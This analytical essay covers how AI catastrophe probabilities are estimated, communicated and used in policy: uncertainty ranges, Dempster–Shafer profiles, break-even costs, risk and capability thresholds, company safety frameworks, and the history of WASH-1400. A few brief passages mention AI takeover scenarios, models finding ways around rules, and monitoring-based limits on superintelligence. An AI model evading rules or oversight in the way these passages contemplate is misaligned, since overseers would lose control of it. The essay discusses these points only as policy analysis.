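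The superforecasters' percentage losses from rounding look enormous partly because their errors were so small. A 2% forecast for an event that doesn't happen has an error score of 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 7.1%, the middle of the lowest of seven equal categories, raises the score to 0.0051, nearly 13 times the original. Still, the best forecasters lost the most information, and the average superforecaster could reliably distinguish about 11 levels of probability. Forecasters with an hour of training also gained more from precision, whereas education and skill with numbers made no clear difference. An organisation could therefore train its analysts instead of selecting for mathematical ability.

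These results are strong evidence against using "low, medium, high", but much weaker evidence against a well-designed scale of seven words, which lowered most people's accuracy by less than 1%. Nobody in the tournament answered in words, so the comparison also leaves out the misunderstandings that words cause.

The forecasts were made an average of 76 days before the questions closed, so they are weak evidence about forecasts of catastrophes decades away. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that precision helped especially with very rare events. That was true of the superforecasters, but for forecasters as a whole, rounding estimates below 14% to the middle of that band slightly improved scores on a typical question. Most people's small numbers were therefore no more accurate than a rough category. Anyone who gives a figure of 0.3% rather than "under 5%" should have a record of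 accurate small estimates, and nobody has one for AI catastrophes.

The study compared precise numbers with coarse ones, so it also isn't evidence for preferring a bare figure to a figure with a range. "3%, with a range from 0.2% to 10%" gives the same precise estimate as "3%".

### Whether a range costs trust

Suppliers sometimes leave out the range because they fear it will make them look incompetent. Van der Bles and colleagues tested whether it does in four online experiments with 4,249 people in total and in a trial on the BBC News website.

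In one experiment, people read that the UK had 1,484,000 unemployed. Some also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Others saw a sentence saying there was some uncertainty and the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". In the pooled results of the study's four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect, and barely changed trust in the people who produced it. The sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in its source by 0.21. On the BBC site, 1,531 readers took part after reading an article about unemployment. Those who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the figure less certain than those who saw only 3.9%, but they trusted it, and the statisticians, about as much.

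People can reasonably trust a number less when they learn it is uncertain, so the small fall in trust in the number isn't necessarily bad. A supplier should worry about the fall in trust in the source, which came mainly from the vague sentence. Many statements about AI risk carry a similarly vague caveat, such as Hinton's remark that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

These numbers described the present, and their ranges were fairly narrow. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) tested a wider range during the Covid pandemic in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. They told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care, and gave some of them a range of 10% to 34%. The range slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source. In a second study, with 2,309 people in the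 UK, ranges had similarly little effect on trust in forecasts of deaths.

However, Kerr and colleagues cite another Covid study in which people trusted scientists less after seeing a range for future deaths instead of one number. Nobody in these experiments saw a range as wide as 0.2% to 10%, and the public may react differently to one that wide for a disaster. Still, the evidence so far suggests that a supplier risks little by adding a range, and more by adding only a vague warning.

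### Belief and plausibility

The half-seen die comes from Andrew Lohn of CSET. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes reporting two quantities alongside the probability, both from a branch of mathematics called Dempster–Shafer theory. Belief is the strength of the evidence for something, and plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

For the die, with its one star, two blanks and three unknown faces, the belief in a star is 1/6 and the plausibility is 4/6. The gap of 3/6 is ignorance. Lohn writes this as [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], for evidence in favour (C), evidence against (N) and ignorance (I), which add up to one. The estimated probability uses only the faces you have seen:

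p = C / (C + N) = (1/6) / (1/6 + 2/6) = 1/3

Two experts with different profiles can both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% using the formula. An expert with the profile [0.25, 0.75, 0] has no ignorance, so belief and plausibility are both 25%, and this expert thinks of catastrophe as a gamble with known odds. An expert with the profile [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] has a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7%, and so has almost no evidence either way.

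Suppose a $30 billion programme would certainly prevent a catastrophe that costs $100 billion. If the official cares only about average costs and trusts the expert with no ignorance, the programme isn't worth buying, because the expected loss is $25 billion. Research couldn't change that, since this expert claims to know everything relevant. The ignorant expert's 25% is more like the forecaster's 5% hunch, which a single new case could overturn. If a new case added 0.004 of evidence, all pointing towards catastrophe, the profile would become [0.005, 0.003, 0.992] and the probability would rise to 62.5%. An official relying on the ignorant expert should therefore pay for research first and meanwhile prefer measures that are easy to reverse.

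The profiles can also show what a disagreement is about. Lohn points out that two groups with probabilities of 0.1% and 25% could have the same belief in catastrophe, 0.0005. They would agree on the evidence for it and disagree only about the evidence against it. To find out whether this is the case, policymakers would need to ask experts how strong the evidence is on each side, as well as for a probability. This would take almost no extra effort, and it is the best part of the proposal.

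### Objections to the mathematics

The numbers in a profile are at least as hard to estimate as a probability. If the ignorant expert had put ignorance at 99% instead of 99.6% and kept belief at 0.001, the evidence against would be 0.009 and the probability would be 10% instead of 25%. Few people could say which level of ignorance is right. Lohn accepts that experts have had less practice giving these numbers than giving probabilities, and argues that the aim is to describe the risk better, not just to measure it.

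Combining experts' estimates is harder still. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain, and they have separate evidence. If the rest of each expert's weight is ignorance, Lohn's calculation gives a combined belief of 32%. If the rest is evidence against a catastrophe, the result depends on the rule used to combine them. The weight on both experts being right about a catastrophe is 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, and the weight on both being right about no catastrophe is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule drops the conflict and scales up what is left, so belief and plausibility are both 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%.

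The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh found a well-known case in which Dempster's rule for combining evidence goes wrong. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour 1%. Another is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. A tumour is the only diagnosis that both allow, with a combined weight of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The other 0.9999 is conflict, as *Resolving Zadeh's Paradox* (2025) explains. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides 0.0001 by 0.0001, so a tumour comes out as certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

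Dempster's rule isn't solely at fault, because it gives the same answer as combining the opinions with ordinary probability theory when nobody admits any ignorance. The trouble comes from treating both doctors as infallible. If each instead has a one-in-ten chance of being unreliable, and that tenth counts as ignorance, the same rule gives meningitis and concussion about 47% each and the tumour about 1%. But someone has to choose the one-in-ten figure. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* adds that no theory can show beforehand whether the rule's result should be trusted. Lohn calls the variety of rules and their sometimes strange results "an important shortcoming".

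The most practical objection to reporting an interval is that it doesn't determine what to do. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2018) compares standard rules for choosing when the probabilities are unknown. Some rank options by their worst outcome, some by their best, and others by an average or by how much the decision-maker might regret the choice. In an example with four investments worth considering, each comes first under at least one of five rules.

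The $30 billion programme has the same problem. For the expert with no ignorance, every rule based on the interval gives 25%, and the programme isn't worth its price. For the ignorant expert, the expected loss could be anywhere from $0.1 billion to $99.7 billion, so the programme is worth buying for an official who plans for the worst but not for one who hopes for the best.

A common solution is to turn the profile back into a probability by dividing the ignorance equally among the possible outcomes. This protects the official from accepting a series of bets that is certain to lose money. The ignorant expert's 25% then becomes 49.9%, and the programme is worth buying. But the result depends on how many outcomes the analyst lists. If the analyst splits "no catastrophe" into three different ways of avoiding one, the ignorance is divided among four outcomes instead of two. The figure falls back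 to 25% and the programme is no longer worth buying, even though there is no new evidence about AI.

Denœux thinks there is a better case for a rule that uses only the best and worst values and puts a chosen weight on each. For the ignorant expert, the programme is worth buying if the worst case gets more than about 30% of the weight. That weight expresses how cautious the public wants to be, which an expert can't learn by studying AI. The official should set it openly, and the supplier should report the interval without building a weight into it.

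## Using the number to make a decision

Before officials spend months arguing over a probability, they should spend an hour finding out whether the answer would change what they do. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster that does $1 trillion of damage. If the chance is 0.2%, halving it removes 0.1 percentage points, and 0.1% of $1 trillion is $1 billion, so the safeguard just pays for itself. In general:

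break-even probability = cost ÷ (share of the risk removed × damage)

At 0.1% the safeguard prevents $500 million of damage on average, which is less than it costs. At 1% it prevents $5 billion, and at 25%, $125 billion. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 25% should therefore both vote for the safeguard, even though the first may think the second is hysterical. Only a person whose estimate is below 0.2% has a reason to vote against it, so the meeting would do better to hear that person's reasons than to settle whether the true figure is 1% or 25%.

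The formula can also show that people are arguing about the wrong input. The assumption that the safeguard halves the risk is a guess too. If it removes only a fiftieth of the risk, the break-even probability rises to 5%, which now falls between the two experts' estimates. An engineer who can test the safeguard may then be more useful than another forecaster.

### When one figure decides the outcome

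Suppose the official could instead buy a stronger safeguard that costs $20 billion and removes 90% of the risk. It costs $19 billion more than the first and removes a further 40% of the original risk, so the extra money is well spent only if the chance of the disaster is above 4.75%. If estimates of that chance range from 1% to 25%, the official can conclude that a safeguard is worth buying, but not which one to buy.

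The five experts whose answers ran from 0.1% to 40% had a median of 2% and an average of 10.5%. An official who relies on the median buys the cheap safeguard, and one who relies on the average buys the strong one. If the chance is 10.5%, the average total cost, including damage the safeguard fails to prevent, is $53.5 billion with the cheap safeguard and $30.5 billion with the strong one.

If the official thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, the official should use the average of their probabilities, because expected damage rises in a straight line with the probability. An official who has to choose today and cares only about average costs needs nothing else.

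The range matters again if the official can wait for more research. Suppose the 10.5% is the average of two theories that seem equally likely, one putting the risk at 1% and the other at 20%. Without the research, the official buys the strong safeguard, for an average total cost of $30.5 billion. If research first showed which theory was right, the official would buy the cheap safeguard under the first theory (total cost $6 billion) and the strong one under the second ($40 billion), for an average of $23 billion. Provided it finishes before the disaster can happen, the research is therefore worth up to $7.5 billion to this official, but it would be worth nothing to one who was certain that the risk was 10.5%.

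### Limits on risk and limits on ability

Companies that release several AI models a year rarely do this calculation for each one, because it is quicker to set a limit in advance and check every new model against it. One kind of limit, a risk threshold, caps the probability and size of a harm. For example, a new model might be allowed to raise the yearly chance of a $1 billion cyberattack by at most 0.1 percentage points. Another kind, a capability threshold, is a level of AI ability at which the developer must add safeguards.

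*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a paper by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), recommends that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. Suppose a company will accept at most a one-in-1,000 yearly chance that its AI helps someone carry out a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. Using a risk model, it estimates the chance at one in 20,000 if the AI can only explain textbook biology, and at one in 200 if the AI can correct a novice's mistakes in the laboratory. The company makes that second ability its capability threshold. It then works out which safeguards, such as identity checks and monitoring, would bring the risk below one in 1,000, and promises to have them in place before it releases a model that reaches the threshold. After that, it tests each model's abilities,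 which it can measure more reliably than the chance of an attack.

A company that doesn't first decide how much risk is acceptable may set its limits at very different levels of danger without noticing. Its limit for hacking might allow ten times as much expected harm as its limit for biology, and it would then spend too little on reducing the hacking risk and too much on the biology risk. Setting the acceptable risk in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

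Koessler and colleagues don't think a risk estimate alone should decide whether a model is released, because the estimates are too unreliable. If an estimate exceeds the limit, the company might have to run further tests, or tell its board or a regulator, who could veto the release. They would also let a company keep a capability threshold that the estimates suggest is too lax, if it has good reason to distrust the estimates. That is reasonable for now, but because almost all such estimates are unreliable, a company will usually have a reason to dismiss one it dislikes.

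Someone also has to choose the acceptable risk, and there is no standard value. Many regulators limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million a year, but limits for an accident that kills 1,000 people vary from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country. Regulators have mostly borrowed limits from one another. Few have worked them out from costs and benefits, which for AI would mean putting a monetary value on things like scientific discoveries.

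The limit also has to cover the same dangers as the estimate. US regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers in a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is about the same total. If they had applied the new limit to each danger separately, a launch could have passed with three times the intended risk. An AI company could likewise accept too much risk by dividing "cyberattacks" into ten scenarios and comparing each with a limit meant for all of them.

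### The case for capability thresholds, and SaferAI's reply

Many AI developers doubt that risk thresholds are workable yet. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build the most advanced AI, makes this case in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). Its main concern is that AI lacks the data and the well-understood failures that let aviation regulators set a limit per flight-hour. The Forum calls capability thresholds an "effective compromise" between risk thresholds and limits on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. It accepts that capability thresholds alone can fail to account for how people will use a system, and it would like to move towards risk thresholds if the estimates improve.

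The comparison with older industries came up again when experts from AI companies, governments, aviation and nuclear power met at the AI Action Summit. Some thought AI was too new and too general for such limits. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing its limits, according to the OECD's summary of the meeting, also titled *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. The reply is fair, but it supports starting work on limits more than it supports enforcing one now.

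SaferAI, which built the ransomware model, thinks the compromise gives up too much. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that a model's abilities are a source of risk, not a measure of it, and that a test score is an input to a risk model and can't replace one. Papadatos has also complained that Anthropic replaced precise capability thresholds with descriptions that outsiders couldn't check. The thresholds are also easy to change. Anthropic calls its policy on them, the Responsible Scaling Policy, a "living document", and it is now on its third version.

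A company can revise a probability limit as well, but people would notice a change from one in 1,000 to one in 100, while they might not notice a change from "substantially helps" to "meaningfully helps". But a company can also get under a fixed probability limit by lowering its estimate, which outsiders would find harder to spot than a change to the limit.

Experts outside SaferAI also want more than one kind of limit. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The experts agreed that risk thresholds should inform decisions about release (1.22) and, less strongly, that companies should use them to set capability thresholds (0.56). They disagreed with having a single threshold for unacceptable risk (−0.67) and wanted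 separate ones for different harms, such as deaths and economic damage (1.22). On whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a release, the average was 0. Most of the experts came from a network that advises the OECD, and the survey did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea.

### Absolute limits alongside probabilities

Touzet and colleagues propose combining probabilities with absolute requirements, which a system must meet however unlikely the situation. They looked at five fields (nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines) and found both approaches in all of them. An airliner must be able to climb safely if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, even if its designers calculate that such a failure is very unlikely. Banks estimate their probable losses, but regulators also require them to show that they would survive a specified recession.

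The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, doesn't accept probabilities as grounds for certifying that a hull will stay watertight, because nobody can verify them. Engineers have to produce evidence that others can check, such as test results and records of where the materials came from.

For AI, Touzet and colleagues argue that some harms are so severe that their probability "must" be zero, and that developers should have to prove that it is. They admit that nobody can do this for current systems. Engineers can list the accidents a reactor must withstand because they designed it and know the physics, but developers train an AI model on data and then find out what it can do. The model may also find ways around a rule, and nobody can safely stage a real loss of control as a test. Touzet and colleagues therefore want more research on provably safe AI.

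Asking for a probability of zero goes too far, because the older absolute requirements don't achieve that either. An aircraft that can climb on one engine can still crash if both fail. The one-engine rule only prevents people from dismissing one specific failure by arguing that it probably won't happen. Regulators could set similar rules for AI today without any proof of safety. For example, they could require that a model have no live internet connection during training. An inspector could check this, and a company couldn't get an exemption by estimating that the risk is only 0.01%.

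### What AI companies do now

Most decisions that AI companies have described publicly are based on graded terms and evidence about abilities. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for dangerous abilities. "High" means a system could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and "Critical" means it could open new ones. A system that reaches High can be released only if OpenAI's staff judge that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

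OpenAI put some very expensive training on hold in August 2026, after a July security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and early evidence that its unreleased Astra model might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The figures in the report are practical. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of spotting a concern, and its extra monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covers.

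OpenAI probably didn't need a probability of catastrophe here. If a two-week delay is minor compared with the harm, "may be Critical" is a good enough reason to pause, just as 1% and 25% both justified the $1 billion safeguard. Deciding when to restart is harder, because OpenAI needs evidence that the risk is now low enough, and outsiders can't tell from "sufficiently minimize" whether the evidence meets that standard.

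OpenAI aims to use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. The company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The company doubted that they could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new generation of models brings abilities that are hard to foresee.

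A safety case doesn't have to contain a probability, and adding one can be discouraging. If a case depends on ten claims and reviewers are 95% sure of each, they should be only about 60% sure that all ten are true, assuming the claims are independent. To be 99% sure of the whole case, they need to be 99.9% sure of each claim. The claims in a real case are unlikely to be independent, so 60% is only a rough guide, but a case may be weak even if each of its claims looks solid.

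Another weakness of safety cases is that their writers are trying to prove that the system is safe. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that this encourages them to overlook evidence that it isn't, and that they would do better to try to show that the system is unsafe. Touzet and colleagues add that a safety case needs only enough evidence to support its conclusion, so it doesn't map all the ways things could go wrong. They would use a risk model as part of the evidence for a safety case.

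The February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy sets out what the whole industry would need to do to keep catastrophic risks "reliably low". A table matches levels of AI ability with the safeguards Anthropic thinks they need, and the company lists its own plans separately. "Low" could mean 1% or one in a million. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. The two are consistent, since the policy describes what companies should aim for and Hubinger was predicting what will happen, but someone who read only the policy would get a very different idea of what Anthropic's staff believe from someone who saw only Hubinger's estimate.

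Probabilities mostly appear in places other than companies' capability thresholds, such as outside researchers' risk models and employees' personal estimates. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies setting these thresholds seemed to ask mostly whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, not how likely that was, although at least one planned to start considering likelihood. At the end of 2025, Touzet and colleagues still found that public attempts to estimate AI risk were largely limited to measuring abilities.

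The newest proposal uses a number other than a probability of harm. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI called for industry-wide limits on how far AI can surpass human abilities, with developers showing that their safeguards are good enough before they pass each limit. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model, and the shared measures would include perplexity, which measures how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Companies can compare perplexity on the same text, so it would be much harder to dispute than an estimated probability of catastrophe. But perplexity is only distantly related to harm, and somebody still has to decide which safeguards to require at each level.

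### How people react to numbers

The best evidence on whether officials would decide better if companies gave them probabilities comes from national security. Some people in that field avoid precise probabilities because they fear that numbers make guesses look scientific and encourage rash decisions. Jeffrey Friedman, who led the study of rounded forecasts, tested these concerns with Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), using survey experiments on national security professionals.

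Professionals who read probabilities as numbers were less willing to support risky actions, and more willing to gather further information, than those who read them in words. But when the professionals estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those whose estimates were worst. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser think that training might correct this.

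So the danger in "3%" may come more from the person who supplies it than from the official who reads it, which is a reason to fund training for forecasters before funding efforts to explain forecasts to ministers. The results may not carry over to AI, because the professionals were answering survey questions with nothing at stake. It is also unclear which choice they would consider risky. Releasing a powerful model is risky, but so is banning one that might have cured diseases, so people who become more cautious after seeing a number could favor either release or a ban.

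Hearing a number also pulls people's later estimates towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In a 1970s experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people watch a rigged wheel of fortune and then guess what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median guess was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. The participants could see that the wheel was irrelevant to the question, whereas an official who has just heard a Nobel laureate put AI risk at 10% has a much better reason to stay close to that figure.

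Before a committee sees any estimate, its members can work out the break-even probability and privately write down what they think the risk is. This helps protect their decision from being swayed by the number in the report. If the break-even is 0.2% and they all wrote down more than 1%, a 25% on the report's first page can't distort the decision much.

Working out the break-even probability first also helps when caveats get lost. Once someone enters an estimate in a spreadsheet as "0.03", the formulas use it without the caveat that it was a guess. A supplier can reduce this problem by sending a conclusion that already includes the uncertainty, such as "buy the safeguard if the risk is above 0.2%; our estimates run from 1% to 25%". If somebody shortens that to "buy the safeguard", the decision is still right because even the lowest estimate is above the break-even.

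### Estimates that end up just under the limit

A limit gives people a reason to change the estimate. Suppose the limit is a 0.1% chance of an attack in a year, and a company's risk model multiplies five factors to get 0.3%. If the analysts lower each factor by a fifth, which is well within its uncertainty, the result is 0.098% and the product can go on sale. Each change looks reasonable by itself, and nobody has lied.

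Koessler and colleagues warn that a numerical method can add a "veneer of plausibility" to the result a company wanted in this way. They suggest bringing in outside assessors, or giving each step of the risk model to a different assessor. Splitting up the steps would help in the example, since an assessor who sees only one factor doesn't know which way to push it or how far. It doesn't help if the company chose the assessors because they tend to be optimistic. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues were more worried about companies playing down risks to stay under a threshold (1.44) than about nearly anything else in the survey. The statement they agreed with most was that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56).

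Using capability thresholds instead of a probability doesn't remove the temptation to understate a model's abilities. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic rewrote its policy partly because the old one gave it a reason not to declare that it had reached a higher threshold, since doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. This could have given a misleading picture of the risk, and Anthropic deserves credit for admitting it. The new policy separates what the company thinks the whole industry should do from what it plans to do itself. That makes it easier to be honest about a model's abilities, but leaves Anthropic less firmly committed to acting on them.

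Anthropic's main reason was that slowing down alone would let less careful developers take the lead. Koessler and colleagues had already described the problem with including this argument in a risk estimate. If every company counts only the risk it adds to what its competitors will do anyway, each can behave recklessly because it expects the others to. OpenAI also cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. A company loses much less by reporting a bad result when every company has the same limit and someone independent measures the risk.

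### Tiny probabilities of enormous harm

Break-even analysis stops working when the harm is large enough. Suppose an analyst counts everybody who might ever live, and assumes a billion people will be alive at any time for the next billion years. If each lives for 100 years, that is 10¹⁶ people. At $10 million a life, human extinction would cost $10²³, and a $1 billion safeguard that halves the risk would pay for itself if the risk were above one in 50 trillion. No evidence could show that the risk from AI is lower than that, so the safeguard would pass the break-even test regardless of the evidence.

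It also justifies almost anything else. Somebody could propose spending $1 billion to speed up AI, because AI might prevent a pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone, and the chance of that is surely above one in 50 trillion too. A government that used this test would have to fund both programmes. The test would also justify a world police force or a ban on computers, and the loss of people's freedom would barely change the result.

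Some small probabilities rest on good evidence, so it would be a mistake to ignore them all. RAND estimated that an asteroid big enough to devastate the planet hits about once in 10 million years, and it makes sense to spend some money on looking for one. A better rule than ignoring small probabilities is to ask whether the evidence shows that the action would lower the risk at all. Finding an asteroid early gives people a chance to deflect it, and nobody has a comparable argument that looking for asteroids makes an impact more likely. People can still argue about whether many AI policies would raise or lower the risk.

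People who worry about AI often reply that this problem doesn't apply to them, since they think the risk is 5% or 10%, not one in 50 trillion. That's a fair answer for a policy that might remove a large part of the risk. But if supporters of a small grant or a minor rule can claim only that it lowers a 10% risk by a billionth, their case again rests entirely on how vast the harm would be. An official should therefore ask for evidence of how much a policy would change the probability, as well as evidence for the probability itself.

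### Choosing what works across the range

When people can't agree on a probability, they can look for a choice that turns out reasonably well whichever of them is right. Robust decision making, a method associated with RAND, does this systematically. Analysts test each option in many possible futures, look for the conditions in which it fails badly, and then try to improve it. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, planners use the method widely for climate and disaster risks, but its suitability for advanced AI is "largely untested".

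A small version is possible with the two safeguards. The table gives the average total cost in billions of dollars, which is the price of the safeguard plus the expected remaining damage.

| Chance of the disaster | No safeguard | $1 billion safeguard | $20 billion safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 1.5 | 20.1 |
| 1% | 10 | 6 | 21 |
| 5% | 50 | 26 | 25 |
| 25% | 250 | 126 | 45 |

One way to compare the options is by regret, which is how much more an option costs than the best choice at the same probability. If the probability is 25%, doing nothing costs $205 billion more than the strong safeguard, and the cheap safeguard costs $81 billion more. The strong safeguard's largest regret is $19.1 billion, when the probability is only 0.1%. An official who wants to minimize the largest possible regret would buy the strong safeguard, without having to decide which probability is right.

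But if the chance is 0.1%, the government has spent $20 billion on that protection to prevent $900 million of expected damage, when it could have spent the money on hospitals. Someone who thinks 0.1% is by far the most likely figure will reasonably ask why the 25% row should have so much influence.

The method's main weakness is the choice of rows. If the table stopped at 5%, the largest regret for the cheap safeguard would be only $1 billion, and it would easily beat the strong one. So people argue over the highest figure worth including instead of the best estimate, and those who want a strict policy have a reason to add a 50% row. Officials still have to judge probabilities, because leaving out a row treats that probability as impossible. But the method lets everyone see which row the decision depends on and concentrate on the evidence for it.

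The method is most useful when it leads people to invent a better option. Suppose the government buys the cheap safeguard and also spends $1 billion on preparing the strong one, so that it can pay the remaining $19 billion and switch as soon as there are signs that the risk is high. If the chance is 0.1%, this costs $2.5 billion, far less than buying the strong safeguard at once. If the chance is 25% and only a tenth of the danger comes before the switch, the total is $56 billion, $11 billion more than the best choice. Each of the original options has a larger worst case.

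But if half the danger comes before the switch, the total rises to $96 billion, and the government would have done much better to buy the strong safeguard at the start. The flexible plan therefore depends on early warning. It suits AI-assisted fraud, where losses climb month by month and a regulator can watch them. It suits an AI takeover much less well if no smaller disasters come first, and experts on AI risk disagree about whether they would.

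Robust decision making also takes more work than reading a percentage. Somebody has to model how each option performs in each future, and those models have the same gaps as the risk models that produce single figures. A real exercise would measure deaths, lost freedom and delayed medicines as well as money, and an option that does well on one may do badly on another. The official still has to choose among these trade-offs and defend the choice in public. The extra work is probably justified for a decision that two hundred people will argue over for years, but a single line of arithmetic is enough for a $1 billion safeguard with a break-even probability of 0.2%.

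## How single risk figures worked out in nuclear power, spaceflight and climate policy

Nuclear regulators, NASA and US climate officials have each relied on a single number for a danger that nobody could measure directly. People have since checked those numbers against events, or at least argued over them for years.

### Nuclear power

In the 1960s the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, wanted to get rid of an embarrassing estimate from its 1957 study, WASH-740, that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. The AEC put the chance of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor per year, but that figure came from a poll of experts. Some of them refused to answer because they thought the number was unknowable, according to Bartel (2016), *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, a history published by the current regulator.

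An update in 1965 gave worse results because reactors had grown, and the AEC didn't publish it. Two attempts to add probabilities had failed. One put the upper limit at two major accidents a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors, and the other gave probabilities from one in 100 million to one in 10 quadrillion. The AEC's staff thought these numbers useless, according to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* by the regulator's historian, Thomas Wellock (2021).

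By 1972 a senator was demanding the unpublished update of WASH-740, and environmental officials wanted the AEC to justify leaving the worst accidents out of its reviews. Congress also had to decide whether to extend the Price-Anderson Act, which covers liability for nuclear accidents. The AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to produce a new study that included probabilities. Some of its leaders hoped this would bury WASH-740, and one commissioner said he would oppose the study if it showed a single death. Stephen Hanauer, the adviser who recruited Rasmussen, asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

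About 60 people worked on it for three years, and it cost about $4 million. They started from a mishap such as a broken pipe and traced what would happen if each safety system worked or failed. To estimate how often a system would fail, they looked at the pump faults, valve faults and human mistakes that could cause the failure, many of which had been recorded and could be counted.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. That was 50 times the one in a million the commissioners had expected, and small leaks and human error contributed more of the risk than the huge pipe breaks regulators had prepared for. But the executive summary was reassuring. It said 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteor was, and that the probabilities might be wrong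 by a factor of five either way.

Reactors of the kind in the study had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt. By the rule of three, that record could show only that the rate was below about one melt in 67 reactor-years. The study's estimate of one in 20,000 was about 300 times lower, and that further reduction depended on its model.

Members of Congress complained that the summary was misleading, and the NRC appointed seven outside experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to examine the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, couldn't tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. They were certain that its error bands were too narrow, but could not say by how much. The study had too little data, sometimes used the wrong statistics, and did not deal properly with "common cause"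 failures, in which one event disables several systems at once. Even so, Lewis and colleagues thought the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety*, a later report by the consultancy Science Applications, Inc., was more favourable to nuclear power, concluding that the study's results were probably 12 times too high. It agreed that the error bands were too narrow, by a factor of 13.

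In January 1979 the NRC's chairman sent Congress a new policy statement in which the commission withdrew its endorsement of the Reactor Safety Study's executive summary and said it did not regard the overall risk figure as reliable (Hendrie, 1979). Staff could still use the study to compare designs or rank types of accident, but not as the main basis for any decision. They also had to send the Lewis review with every copy, so that nobody would receive the number without the criticism. Newspapers reported that the agency had revoked its support, but the agency denied this in a reply to a letter from that month, which has since been released (NRC, 2024).

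Ten weeks after the policy statement, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. An indicator light showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent, so the operators thought it had closed. They cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the core melted. Rasmussen's team had not foreseen that exact sequence, but it was a small leak made worse by human error. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the NRC had made no systematic use of the study when reviewing designs. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that research and regulation were neglecting small leaks and human error. People had spent three years arguing about the study's total risk figure and had mostly ignored its more useful ranking of risks.

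The President's Commission also concluded from the study's probabilities that such an accident was to be expected within the 400 reactor-years that US plants had run. It was presumably relying on the estimates for leaks like this one, which the study rated as far more likely than core melts. The headline figure doesn't support the conclusion, since a one in 20,000 chance of a core melt per reactor-year comes to only 2% over 400 reactor-years.

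After the accident, the NRC paid for the research the study had lacked, on fires, earthquakes and human mistakes. Its new assessment, published in 1990 with 15 more years of data, gave similar but somewhat lower risks. The NRC now has an objective of no more than one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years, which its staff use to judge which proposed safety upgrades to existing plants are worth pursuing. The NRC (1997) warned that its safety goals do not replace its regulations or define adequate protection, so a plant with a very low calculated risk must still have its backup systems.

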